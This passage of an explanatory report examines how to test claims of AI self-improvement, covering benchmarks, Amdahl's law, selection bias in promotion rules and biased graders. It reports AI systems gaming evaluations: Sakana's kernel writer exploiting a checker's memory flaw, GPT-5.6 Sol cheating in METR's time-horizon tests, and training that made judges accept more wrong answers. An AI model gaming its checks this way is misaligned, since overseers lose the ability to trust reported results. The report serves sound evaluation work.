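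*ReSkill* (2026) describes a robot system that runs the complete task before adopting any change. Its average success rate across ten tasks rose from 30.0% to 86.2%. Part of that rise may come from selection, because the researchers measured it on the same layouts they used during development. The tasks also differed from Wang's. The results still illustrate the limits of checking steps separately. In a tool-storage task, the robot succeeded in 176 of 202 late attempts, and in 24 of the 26 failures every individual step had passed its check.

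### Sakana AI's CUDA Engineer

The tests in the robot study were too weak to ensure progress. In February 2025, a system from the Japanese startup Sakana AI found a way to bypass its test.

*The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) described a system that wrote kernels, which are small programs that perform one operation on a graphics processor. It wrote them in CUDA, Nvidia's platform for such programs. Faster kernels make AI models cheaper to train and run, so a system that writes them could in principle speed up its own development. A language model translated an operation from PyTorch, a widely used software library, into a CUDA kernel, and a checker compared the kernel's output with PyTorch's. The system then produced variations on the correct kernels, timed them, and used the faster ones as examples for the next batch.

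The report covered 250 operations from KernelBench. The system matched or beat PyTorch on 186 of them, with a median speed-up of 1.52 times, and was at least 50 times faster on a few. Sakana also published more than 17,000 kernels that it described as verified. Its announcement, quoted in *Import AI 401* (Clark, 2025), featured speed-ups "as high as 10—100x". Even on the original figures, this described the extremes, since the median speed-up over all 250 operations was 1.34 times.

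Users of the social network X soon tested the kernels, and one measured a threefold slowdown, as Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims* recounts. Sakana then apologized in a statement reproduced in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*. The company explained that its system had exploited a flaw in how the checking code used memory, which let some kernels escape the correctness check. The system had also found other loopholes in the benchmark's tasks.

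The search favored any kernel that passed the check and ran quickly, and a kernel that skips the work is very fast, so the system could have produced one without intending to deceive. A longer search would have been more likely to find such kernels. The highest speed-ups should have prompted the closest inspection, since a fiftyfold gain over a mature library is surprising.

Sakana's chief executive, David Ha, later said that the corrected gain would be "closer to the 10% to 100% level", according to Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*, a summary of an article in Nikkei Asia. In the company's follow-up paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran a revised system on 200 of the tasks and got an average speed-up of 3.13 times. When they excluded tasks with exploitable flaws, the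 average fell to 1.49 times, a 49% gain that is within Ha's range. They also showed examples of kernels that passed KernelBench's checks with false speed-ups of 50 to 120 times.

The new checker runs each kernel with several starting values and input settings, and times it in more than one way. Under these tests, the system still produced kernels up to 2.5 times as fast as PyTorch. For some simple operations, however, the speedup was smaller on input sizes that the search had not used.

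Sakana's published kernels still needed checking a year later. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) compared a newer system with Sakana's archive on 59 problems. The researchers first screened the fastest kernel that the archive listed as correct for each problem. If it exploited the benchmark or merely called PyTorch, they rejected it and screened the next fastest. Sakana could have tested for this kind of fault at the start by submitting a kernel that did nothing and seeing whether the checker accepted it.

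## Why success on the parts does not establish the whole

Sakana's system went wrong because one of its tests was faulty. But even accurate tests of every part may not show whether the whole process works, and much of the reason is arithmetic.

### Chains of steps

If a process needs ten steps and each independently succeeds 95% of the time, all ten succeed about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). With fifty steps, all succeed about 8% of the time.

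One cycle of the invoice agent has about five steps: collect the day's mistakes, draft new instructions, test them, choose between versions, and save the winner. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, all fifty steps in ten cycles succeed only about 8% of the time, but that figure is the agent's chance of success only if a single failure ruins the run. If a failed step just wastes that evening's cycle, about 77% of cycles still work (0.95⁵), and the agent gets seven or eight chances to improve. But every later cycle starts from a damaged instruction file if a failed step corrupts it and nobody notices.

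The calculation also assumes that failures are independent. If failures always happen together, ten such steps all succeed 95% of the time. If no two ever happen together, all ten succeed only 50% of the time. In every case, a process that needs all its steps can't succeed more often than its least reliable step.

Checking can matter more than a small gain in skill. Suppose a checker catches every failure and the system can retry each failed step once, again with a 95% chance of success. Each step then succeeds 99.75% of the time, and a chain of fifty steps succeeds 88% of the time. But a second try helps only if it can succeed where the first one failed. Wang's household robot had 27 tries at its shelf problem, and none fixed the recorded failure.

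### A faster part and a faster whole

Some claims are about speed instead of reliability. How much a faster part speeds up the whole depends on how much of the time that part took to begin with. Amdahl's law, which takes its name from the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the relation. If a part takes a fraction p of the original time and becomes s times faster, while everything else stays the same, then

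overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If coding takes 40 hours of a 100-hour research project, making it 8 times faster cuts that time to 5 hours. The other 60 hours remain, so the project takes 65 hours and is about 1.5 times faster. Even instant coding would make the project only about 1.7 times faster.

Repeating the same improvement adds less overall speed each time. A second eightfold improvement would cut coding from 5 hours to under 40 minutes, but the overall speed-up would rise only from 1.54 to 1.65. If a self-improving system keeps getting better at the same part of its work, each further improvement will soon add little to its overall speed.

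The law assumes that people keep doing the same work, and they may not. A team with faster coding might run more experiments and learn more in the same 100 hours. It might also spend more of its time waiting for computers. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*, OpenAI describes its research as a chain of steps and says agents have sped up several of them. The company also cautions that available computing power may increasingly determine how fast experiments can run.

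Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) is a real example. In it, language models propose changes to programs, automatic tests score the results, and the best programs become starting points for further changes. AlphaEvolve produced a kernel about 23% faster than the old one for training Gemini, the family of models it runs on. Google reported that the faster kernel cut Gemini's training time by about 1%.

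A kernel that runs 1.23 times as fast takes 81% of its former time, which saves 19%. If that saving equals 1% of the whole training run, the kernel originally took about 0.01/0.19, or 5%, of the run. (If "23% faster" means 23% less time, the share is about 4%.) In a 100-day run, the kernel's time would have fallen from about 5.3 days to 4.3, so further work on it could save at most another 4.3 days.

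The two figures are consistent with the law but don't test it, because almost any such pair would imply some share of running time for the kernel. A real test would compare the implied 5% with a direct record of how long the kernel ran. A saving of 1% is worth having on a very expensive training run, but it is a small contribution to the next round of improvement, and much less than someone who had heard only the 23% would expect.

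### Parts that affect one another

Amdahl's law assumes the rest of the process stays the same, but changing one part often affects how much another part contributes. Suppose the invoice agent gets a better drafting prompt but still compares drafts on 40 practice invoices. Some drafts are now good, but the scores are too noisy to identify them, so accuracy barely improves. A larger practice set alone doesn't help either, because with the old prompt all the drafts are poor. Together, the two changes might add ten percentage points to accuracy, but a developer who tried them one at a time would have dropped both.

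A factorial test can detect this by running every combination of old and new parts. Alzahrani ran one on the simulated investment agent, which contains no language model. The agent's generator gives the portfolio-picking stage three inputs: the average return of each asset, the covariance (a measure of how the assets move together), and a set of possible futures. Alzahrani tested all eight combinations of keeping these inputs or replacing them with clean versions drawn from the simulated market's history. Each combination was scored by its Sharpe ratio, which is average return divided by volatility. With nothing replaced, the ratio was 0.635.

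| Replaced with a clean version | Change in Sharpe ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Covariance | −0.001 ± 0.001 |
| Average returns | +0.020 ± 0.206 |
| Possible futures | +0.079 ± 0.066 |
| Average returns and possible futures | +0.221 ± 0.160 |
| All three | +0.218 ± 0.164 |

The separate gains from average returns and possible futures add up to about 0.10, less than half the gain from replacing both. That looks like an interaction, but each combination had only six runs, and the interval for the interaction includes zero. Alzahrani calls the question unresolved and estimates that 20 to 30 runs would settle it. Factorial tests also require many more runs as parts are added, since ten parts have 1,024 combinations.

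The same agent shows that a component can improve on its own metric without improving the whole system. Alzahrani repaired the generator so that its average returns across assets followed the true pattern much more closely. The agent's Sharpe ratio rose by 0.075, but the margin of error was 0.174, so the repair had no detectable benefit. It corrected the direction of the differences between rising markets and crises but made them about twice as large as they should have been. A ten-line method that resampled past returns still did better, with a Sharpe ratio of 0.85 against the agent's 0.63.

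The value of a part also depends on what the rest of the system can do with it. Perfect knowledge of the market's state was worth 0.07 ± 0.08 when the only choice was between two fixed portfolios, and 0.28 ± 0.08 when each state could have its own portfolio. By the same logic, an AI with excellent research ideas would look ordinary in a harness that let it adjust only a few training settings.

### Research tasks with a score to raise

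Benchmarks of AI research test much more than a single function, but they still test only part of self-improvement. An agent receives a system that people have built, tries to improve it, and submits the result, which ends the test. Nobody installs the improvement in the agent or starts a second round from it, so even a perfect score would not show that the agent can improve itself over repeated cycles.

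*Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) describes a benchmark of this type from Scale AI. About 60 researchers contributed to its 45 tasks, which range from choosing training data to designing model architectures. The agent starts with a working baseline and gets up to 12 H100-hours (one H100-hour is an hour's use of one Nvidia H100 chip). It can check its progress any number of times, but a hidden test determines its score. The score is the share of the gap between the baseline and the theoretical best that the agent closes. On one task the baseline solves 11% of problems, so an agent that reaches 74% has closed 63 of the remaining 89 percentage points and scores 71%.

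Before accepting a task, the organizers check that a submission with no changes is marked invalid, and they have agents try to cheat the grader.

The benchmark's first results cover 13 models, with three attempts at each task. GPT-6.2 Astra closed 29.7% of the gap on average, and Claude Fable 5.2 closed 27.4%. No model averaged more than 6.2% on pre-training, the main stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Yi and Gosai hypothesize that a system capable of recursive self-improvement would at least be proficient at these tasks, so they conclude that it has not arrived. The 29.7% figure alone can't support that conclusion, because the theoretical best may be unreachable and the scale has no human reference point. A skilled researcher with 12 hours might score higher or lower.

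OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports an "RSI Index" of 57.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of three models OpenAI released that July, against 41.7% for the earlier GPT-5.5. Alongside the index, it reports that Sol scored 68.3% on debugging research systems, 61.1% on writing kernels, 50.3% on improving another model after its initial training, and 9.7% on a test based on NanoGPT, a small language model. Terra, a cheaper model, beat Sol on the last two tests.

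The unweighted average of Sol's four scores is 47%, so the index must weight them unequally or include other tests. Luna, the smallest model, scored slightly above GPT-5.5 on the index despite doing worse on three of the four tests. 虎嗅网's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026), a Chinese introduction to the subject, points out that OpenAI has not published the full tasks, the weights or the formula, so readers can't treat 57.9% as a pass rate. The 16-point rise does indicate that Sol is better than its predecessor at this set of tasks. Even so, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) placed all three models below the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

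In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested the narrower ability to design experiments and draw conclusions from them. In each of eight tasks, the model under test could only describe the experiments to run. A separate agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the code and ran them, using up to 40 H100-hours. Jaffe and Sherburn also had 24 human experts work under the same conditions, at least two per task, and used the best expert attempt on each task as the standard.

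The main measure is efficiency. If the expert needed 40 hours of computing to reach a certain score and the model needed 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 achieved 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The multiplier for leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before then. The quality of the final result, measured against the expert's, has doubled every 14.6 months throughout. Much of the recent change is therefore in how quickly models reach a good result.

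Jaffe and Sherburn had Opus 4.8 do both jobs as a single agent to check whether splitting the work between two agents had distorted the results. The multiplier was 0.80 with a single agent and 0.84 with the split, so testing the part separately distorted the result little in this case.

Jaffe and Sherburn also put their trend into a published forecasting model. The model's probability of runaway progress driven by better research judgment alone rose from 51% to 88%, and its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call these results naive extrapolations. The results depend on the assumption that, for a given gain in general capability, experimental judgment improves as fast in a large AI company as it does on single-chip tasks with quick, clean scoring. TasteVal can't test that assumption, and without it the trend describes only judgment on the single-chip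 tasks.

### Research that needs a new idea

Agents have done worse when they had to come up with something new. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe Epoch AI's test of whether agents could match a training method from a recent paper that the models had never seen. The method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, lets a model teach itself from its previous mistakes. The agents' experiments used thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and their best attempts achieved 15% of the method's performance gain. Owen (2026) answers the title's question with "No" in the full report of the same name. This first version of the test used only one method developed by humans, so it can't show how the agents would do on others.

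Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on research tasks that had no score to optimize. They took the research questions from two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model use, and additional computing credit to write a paper. The researchers who had worked on the same question then graded the agent's paper as a conference submission. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

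The two papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections, even though the engineering went well. The agents ran hundreds of experiments and repaired almost every technical fault they met, but people had to fix one bug in the harness. Eleven of the team's collaborators had answered a question about this beforehand, and nine of them expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

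The two agents ran hundreds of competent experiments, but these couldn't make up for their poor research judgment early on. One planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both tried their most ambitious ideas first, on small or artificial data sets, and dropped them when the results were poor. They then spent most of their remaining time on weaker ideas.

AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human graders later found, and the agents responded mainly by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. In terms of the earlier calculation, the checker caught the failure but the retry didn't fix it. This may overstate the checker's accuracy, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

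Repeating one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different harness produced nearly all the same failures. According to R&D World, that agent spent all of its $3,000 in just over two days and could not use the roughly 100 hours that remained, whereas the Claude agents left more than half their money unspent. The sample is tiny, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. R&D World also reports that the team disclosed that some of its core members are publicly identified with the view that imminent recursive self-improvement is unlikely. Kirgis and colleagues published the expert reviews so that others could check the grading.

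### Why the results point in different directions

A reader could conclude from TasteVal that AI has overtaken human researchers, or from the shadow evaluations that it is far behind. Results conflict even for the same model. Opus 4.8 wrote the two rejected papers, yet its TasteVal multiplier of 0.84 put it close to the best human experts. Opus 5.5 was more than twice as efficient as those experts, but it closed only about a quarter of the gap on RSI Bench.

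The tests compare the agents with very different things:

| Test | Standard of comparison |
|---|---|
| Yi and Gosai's RSI Bench | The best score that is theoretically possible |
| OpenAI's index | Earlier and smaller OpenAI models |
| Jaffe and Sherburn's TasteVal | The best of at least two experts with the same computing budget |
| Owen and Bye's rediscovery test | One successful method from a human paper |
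| Kirgis and colleagues' shadow evaluations | The standard of a leading conference, after months of human work on the same question |

Epoch's standard is demanding. Researchers mostly publish the methods that worked, so a typical human team with the same budget might also have fallen well short of the published gain.

Results also depend on whether the agent can see its score as it works. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four of their tasks, the multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. An older model's fell by a similar proportion, though with only four tasks neither drop is statistically significant. A reliable score lets agents make many attempts and keep the best, and Anthropic obtained a particularly strong result on a problem that was scored automatically. The task was to train a strong model using only a weaker model's guidance, and to recover as much as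 possible of what the strong model would have learned from correct answers. Two researchers recovered 23% after spending seven days tuning existing methods. Nine agents recovered 97% in five days, with 800 hours of combined work.

Not all tests reward new ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the AI systems' TasteVal submissions, and it found no component that was new to the literature. The human experts' submissions contained none either. On these tasks, an agent can beat people by combining known methods well. Conference papers, however, have to offer something new. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* describes a project in which agents produced 936 studies on themes that people had chosen. The agents' studies scored higher than human papers for rigor, but only 20% introduced a new method, concept or problem, compared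 with 89% of the human papers.

The kind of work that makes AI better determines which test is the better guide to self-improvement. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much of frontier development needs open-ended research and how much consists of raising well-defined scores. TasteVal and Anthropic's experiment deserve more weight if most progress comes from raising such scores, while the rejected papers deserve more weight if progress depends on a few new ideas.

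### The case for testing parts

Component tests are practical because they cost far less than training a whole new model would to see whether an AI's changes improved it. An average TasteVal run by Opus 5.5 cost $282, and an expert's run cost $9,123 including salary.

Component tests also give results sooner. In a July note on measuring AI's contribution to research, METR (2026) calls faster progress in capabilities "intrinsically a lagging metric", because nobody can observe it until a model already has those capabilities.

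When a process performs poorly, testing its parts can help locate the problem. Alzahrani replaced everything the investment agent's generator produced with clean market histories, and this recovered all of the lost performance. Neither removing the trading limit nor simulating more futures recovered any. These results identified the generator as a bottleneck, which the agent's overall score could not have shown.

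Failures of parts can also support stronger conclusions than successes. If an essential step succeeds only 5% of the time, the whole process can succeed at most 5% of the time, but a 95% success rate on that step leaves the whole uncertain. METR (2026) used evidence about abilities in a similar way when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol that June and judged that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and development. It had tried to estimate the model's time horizon, which is roughly the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. After METR discarded the attempts in which the model cheated, the estimate was 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider this measurement robust, so it based its judgment on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend.

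Concluding that the whole process will fail because one part failed can still be wrong for two reasons. First, the test may be unfair. An agent that succeeds on 35% of single attempts will succeed at least once in five independent attempts 88% of the time, so a low score matters less if the agent can try again and recognize a success. Second, the process may not need the part. Poor results on pre-training are evidence against an AI that is supposed to build its successor from scratch, but they are irrelevant to the invoice agent, which never trains a model.

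### When people do the missing part

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents working alone succeed 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. An unattended process that needed all three to succeed on the first attempt would work at most a quarter of the time. OpenAI has continued to release better models anyway, because its staff take over when the agents fail.

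People still supply most of the ideas too. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that OpenAI's researchers attributed the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra mainly to humans. Those working on safety and the later stages of training credited people with all the main ideas. Some pre-training researchers had developed solutions with OpenAI's coding agent, and one said the agent had suggested important ideas.

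A failed part therefore counts against the claim that a cycle runs without people, but it does not refute the claims that AI speeds up development or that each generation of models helps build the next. Those claims depend on how much time the human part takes. Suppose people need 30 of a project's original 100 hours to choose the ideas and fix the agents' failures, and agents do the other 70 hours of work instantly. The project then takes 30 hours and is more than three times faster, even with people involved in every cycle. Whether any company has achieved such a speed-up has to be measured.

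The evidence against full autonomy can also go out of date. In the iXBT report, one OpenAI pre-training researcher was confident that they could judge ideas better than the models, but not that this would last long. The average score on RSI Bench rose from 24.9% to 29.7% between two OpenAI models released about a month apart. Anyone who argues against full autonomy because AI can't yet do one part of the work should name the model and the date of the test, and repeat the test when a stronger model appears.

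## Measuring whether the final system is better

To learn whether a self-improvement process produced a better system, evaluators have to run the finished system and compare its results with the original's. This comparison tests the product claim and requires no knowledge of how the process works. The process also produces many scores, which are easy to mistake for the results of this comparison.

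### The minimum test

For a sound test, Chen, Zhu and Zheng ask for an audited gain of the final system over the initial one on held-out tasks, under a matched budget, with a grader that is independent of the development judge. Held-out tasks are those nobody has used to select a change, a version or a setting, and a matched budget gives both systems equal resources. The result also needs a margin of error.

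The owner of the invoice agent would first keep a copy of the original instruction file and decide in advance which version counts as final, for example the one in use after the twentieth day. Choosing the saved version with the best audit score would make the audit another round of selection. The agent then processes the same 200 locked-away invoices with each version, using the same model and token limit per invoice. A script compares the resulting tables with those of a clerk who has not seen the agent's output.

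Suppose the original version gets 120 of 200 invoices right and the final version gets 146. The gain depends only on the invoices where the two versions differ. If the final version is right on 36 that the original got wrong, and wrong on 10 that the original got right, the net gain is 26 invoices, or 13 percentage points. The standard error is √(36 + 10 − 26²/200)/200, or about 3.3 points, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 7 to 19 points. If each version had read a different set of 200 invoices, the interval would be wider, from about 4 to 22 points. Neither interval includes the variation between runs of the whole improvement process, which can be measured only by repeating the process.

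### How selection creates a false gain

Ten useless rewrites made the invoice agent look about 12 points better on 40 practice invoices. Chen, Zhu and Zheng work out the general case, in which a process scores an initial system and then 99 proposals on a fixed set of tasks, accepting any proposal that scores higher than the current version. No proposal is better than the original. Each score is the true performance plus a random error, and the errors are independent and have the same distribution.

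The first proposal competes with one earlier score, and either is equally likely to be higher, so the process accepts it with probability 1/2. It accepts the second only if that score is the highest of three, which has probability 1/3. The ninety-ninth has to be the highest of 100. The expected number of accepted changes is therefore

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2

About 1.9 of these come from the first nine proposals and 2.3 from the other ninety. The log looks like one from a system that improves quickly and then slows down, which often happens when the gains are real.

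The surviving version has the highest of the 100 scores. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the highest of 100 is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. The initial system's score has an average error of zero, because nobody selected it for scoring well, so the expected gain in the log is also 2.5 standard deviations. At 60% accuracy on 600 practice invoices, the standard deviation is 2 points. The agent would therefore appear to rise from 60% to 65%, but would show no gain on average on new invoices.

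| Useless proposals | Expected accepted changes | Expected false gain with noise of 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.9 | 4.0 points |
| 99 | 4.2 | 5.0 points |
| 1,000 | 6.5 | 6.5 points |

The false gain grows slowly with the number of proposals but in direct proportion to the noise. Using four times as many practice tasks would halve both the noise and the false gain.

Real processes violate these assumptions in both directions. An invoice with a smudged date is hard for every version, so scores on shared tasks tend to rise and fall together. If the errors have a correlation of 0.75, the false gain in the example halves to 2.5 points, although the expected number of accepted changes stays the same. If every version made the same errors, no proposal would score higher and the process would accept nothing. Requiring a minimum margin also reduces the number of accepted changes.

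But an improver that sees which practice invoices the agent got wrong can write rules that fit only those invoices. Its errors are then no longer random, and the false gain may be larger than calculated, so Chen, Zhu and Zheng treat 2.5 standard deviations as a reference point, not a limit.

*Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured part of the effect in a real search. Four agents running Claude Opus 5.5 spent 104 hours training a small language model, Qwen3-4B-Base. From the second day, the agents re-evaluated 23 of their best candidates. For 19 of the 23, the first score was higher than the average of the later ones. The average difference was only 0.4 points, and the largest was 1.1. However, the repeats used the same questions, so they could reveal luck in the model's answers but not whether a model happened to suit those questions.

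### Held-out tasks and null controls

Testing on new questions deals with both kinds of luck, because the process had no chance to select for errors on them. The Athanor agents never learned that a second set of questions existed. Before the work began, the researchers had also fixed a rule for choosing the final model using only the development scores.

A null control measures the false gain by running the same process with useless proposals or shuffled feedback. The owner of the invoice agent could have a model paraphrase the original instructions 99 times without changing any rule, then put the paraphrases through the usual selection script. If the practice score rises by 5 points in this run, compared with 12 in the real one, selection alone could explain 5 of those 12 points. The owner should repeat the null run several times, since the false gain varies from run to run.

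With shuffled feedback, the improver writes real proposals, but the script scores them at random, so their quality does not affect which ones survive. If the resulting agent still does better on held-out invoices, the gain did not depend on useful feedback. The original instructions may have been so poor that almost any rewrite by a capable model would have helped.

Even without a null control, a clean held-out test can show that the final system is better. A null control is useful when the only evidence is a development score, or when someone wants to know what the selection step contributed.

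### Promotion rules that allow for noise

A process can also try to avoid accepting useless changes. *RRSI* (Xia, Han and colleagues, 2026), a method for improving an agent's harness, first scores the unchanged harness several times to measure how much the score varies. It then rejects any new version that scores below the best so far by more than that amount. This rule prevents many small losses from adding up, but it does not guarantee that an accepted change helps.

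*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule called REUSE that comes with a guarantee. The paper distinguishes three causes of false promotions: picking the best of several proposals, testing over many rounds, and adapting later proposals to earlier results on the same tasks. Standard statistical corrections handle the first two but not the third, because they are valid only if nobody used the test tasks to design the proposals.

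REUSE limits what the improver can learn. It compares up to K proposals per round with the current version on a fixed set of tasks, and returns only the decision, without scores or lists of failures. The improver can therefore adapt to the test tasks only through the sequence of past decisions. After p promotions in t − 1 rounds, there are C(t − 1, p) × Kᵖ possible sequences, where C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to choose which rounds had promotions. REUSE divides its total allowance for error, α, among all the comparisons that could arise, so that each one gets

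δ = α / [t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × C(t − 1, p) × Kᵖ⁺¹]

The comparison itself uses only the tasks on which exactly one of the two versions succeeds. If the proposal is no better than the current version, it wins each of these with a probability of at most one half, like a coin toss. REUSE promotes it only if that many wins would be less likely than δ. With α at 5% and eight proposals per round, a proposal in the first round has to win at least 66 of 100 such tasks. In the eleventh round, after two promotions, it has to win 80. (The actual bar is slightly higher, because REUSE reserves part of δ for estimating the size of the gain.)

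Sun and colleagues tested the rule on a program that classifies forest cover from map data. A small language model proposed changes to the program for 200 rounds, and the researchers repeated each run 30 times. They then measured every promoted change on 50,000 examples that no rule had used. These are the results with 2,000 evaluation tasks:

| Promotion rule | True gain, in points | Promotions per run | False promotions in 30 runs |
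|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score wins | 7.04 | 13.0 | 75 |
| Separate 5% test for each proposal | 6.45 | 6.4 | 4 |
| Error allowance split evenly over all tests | 2.35 | 1.3 | 0 |
| REUSE | 7.02 | 3.2 | 0 |

Under the worst rule tested, 20.7% of promotions were false. The even split also avoided false promotions, but it rejected most of the useful changes. It is 50 times stricter than REUSE in the first round, when large improvements are probably easiest to find. With 10,000 evaluation tasks, the even split's true gain rose to 6.90 points, close to REUSE's 7.19.

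Promoting the highest-scoring candidate produced as good a final program as REUSE did, so the false promotions in this experiment did little lasting harm. They matter more to someone reading the log as a record of progress, because nearly a fifth of the improvements it lists were not real. REUSE has not yet been shown to produce similar results on coding agents or model training, and its guarantee no longer holds if the improver sees scores from the evaluation tasks.

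All such rules also miss small improvements. In *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analyze a rule that requires a new version to improve enough on tasks the current one fails and to perform about the same on tasks the current one handles well. They show that as an agent approaches a perfect score, the remaining gains shrink and can take more and more testing to verify. In the theory behind REUSE, detecting a gain half as large takes about four times as many tasks, other things being equal.

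### Graders that share a bias

New tasks do not help if the grader makes the same mistakes as the judge that guided the process. Chen, Zhu and Zheng express this with a simple model. The development judge gives a system its true score plus a bias, b, and some noise. The audit grader gives the true score plus λb and some noise of its own. The number λ measures how much of the judge's bias the grader shares: 0 if it shares none, and 1 if it is the same judge used in the same way. On average,

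audited gain − true gain = λ × (b of the final system − b of the initial system)

Suppose the invoice agent also writes to suppliers about disputed amounts, and a language model that overrates confident letters grades them. After twenty cycles the letters are more confident but no better, and the added confidence raises their scores by 10 points. If the same model audits new letters, it will also show a false gain of 10 points. A grader with a λ of 0.4 will show a false gain of 4 points.

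Using a model from another company as the judge may not bring λ down to zero. In Zhou's self-play study, where training raised the judge's pass rate but not true accuracy, judges from other model families also became easier to fool. The model's own judge accepted 65% of its wrong answers before training and 91% afterwards. The rate rose from 48% to 57% for a Llama judge and from 76% to 92% for a Gemma judge. Since accuracy barely changed, these increases imply a λ of very roughly 0.35 for Llama and 0.6 for Gemma. Even when an answer had to pass all three judges, 55% of the wrong answers were accepted after training, up from 44%.

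Making the judge commit to its own answer before it considered the model's cut the share of wrong answers it accepted from 72% to about 1%. Asking it to recompute the solution while looking at the proposed answer left the share at 72%. A judge that has answered independently will accept a wrong answer only if it has made the same mistake, so the method depends on the judge's ability. School mathematics was easy for this judge, but on problems it can't solve, its own answer would be little protection.

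*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a single grader can affect a result. It describes a search in which evaluators evolve together with the agents they grade. A new evaluator replaces the old one only if it does better on a fixed set of examples with objective or human labels. One of the evolved agents writes proofs for olympiad-level mathematics problems. On a panel of three graders that included the system's own, this agent scored 4.33 out of 7, against 4.07 for a human-designed pipeline. Without the system's own grader, the agent scored 4.03 and the pipeline 4.08.

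Assuming the panel weighted its graders equally, the system's own grader gave the evolved agent about 4.9 and the human-designed pipeline about 4.1. The higher score may reflect real merit, because this grader agreed best with human marks on a separate benchmark. But the search had favored proofs that earlier versions of the grader scored highly, so any weakness shared by those versions and the final grader could have grown during the search. Human graders could settle the question. The standard errors are about 0.4 points, so even the original lead could easily be due to chance.

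The same system's paper-writing agent still outperformed the baseline when the system's own reviewer was removed from the panel. The other three reviewers accepted an average of 44% of its papers, compared with 26% for a baseline whose evaluators had stayed fixed. But all three are AI reviewers, and one accepts AI-written papers at 1.4 to 1.9 times the rate of human-written ones. The coding result is easier to trust because the programs were checked by running tests. The evolved coder passed 82.1% of held-out tasks, and the baseline coder passed 75.0%.

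### How much of the gain survives

Three projects published both development and audit scores, and the share of the gain that survived varied widely:

| Process | Gain on development tasks | Gain in the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Mendel Gödel Machine | +42.4 | +10.0 and +13.3 on two other coding benchmarks |
| Its baseline, HGM | +27.1 | −3.4 and +1.6 on the same two |
| RRSI, legal tasks | +1.1 | +2.3 on held-out legal tasks, about +4 on other office work |
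| RRSI without its restraints | +3.4 | +2.0 and +0.6 |
| Athanor | +51.4 | +39.0 |

*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a coding agent that edits its own harness after comparing its attempts at different tasks, or its own attempt with another version's. The researchers developed it on 60 programming problems from the Polyglot benchmark, where its accuracy rose from 50.8% to 93.2%. They then froze the harness and tested it on two benchmarks of repairs to real software projects.

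The smaller gains there are more likely to mean that much of what the agent learned was specific to Polyglot problems than that it had overfitted the 60 it practiced on. It scored 93.3% on the full set of 225 Polyglot problems, so it did about equally well on the 165 it had not practiced on. The audit gains are also uncertain. The published percentages are consistent with test sets of 60 tasks, on which 10 points is six tasks, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they could do only a few independent runs.

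The RRSI experiments show that development scores can be a poor basis for ranking methods. Xia and colleagues compared their method with four others, starting each from the same harness and giving each the same number of proposals. RRSI made the smallest gain on the legal tasks that guided the search. On held-out legal tasks, all five methods gained similar amounts, between 1.6 and 2.3 points. Larger differences appeared only on three benchmarks of other professional work, where RRSI raised the average from 39.7 to 43.6 and no other method gained more than a point. Testing only on legal tasks would have supported the claim that all five harnesses had improved at legal work, but would have missed most of the difference between them.

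RRSI owes this partly to limiting how many edits a proposal may combine, rejecting edits that mention particular test tasks, and removing parts that have stopped helping. Without these rules, the same search reached the highest development score of any version but gained almost nothing on other work.

Athanor's raw scores understate how well the gain carried over to the held-out questions, because those questions were harder for every model. Qwen's own instruction-trained version of the same model is a better comparison. It scored 66.5 on the development questions and 47.9 on the held-out ones, while the agents' model scored 67.3 and 48.2. On both sets, the agents closed the entire gap between the untrained model and Qwen's version. The 95% interval for the difference between the two trained models on the held-out questions runs from −2.0 to +2.6 points, so neither is clearly better.

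The average combines a large advantage for the agents' model on multi-step tasks in a simulated household with worse results in logic and mathematics. Without the household tasks, the model trailed Qwen's version by about 4 points on both sets, though that comparison predates a final remeasurement with longer answers. The result is also a product claim about a separate small model, since Claude Opus 5.5 itself did not change.

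### Matched budgets

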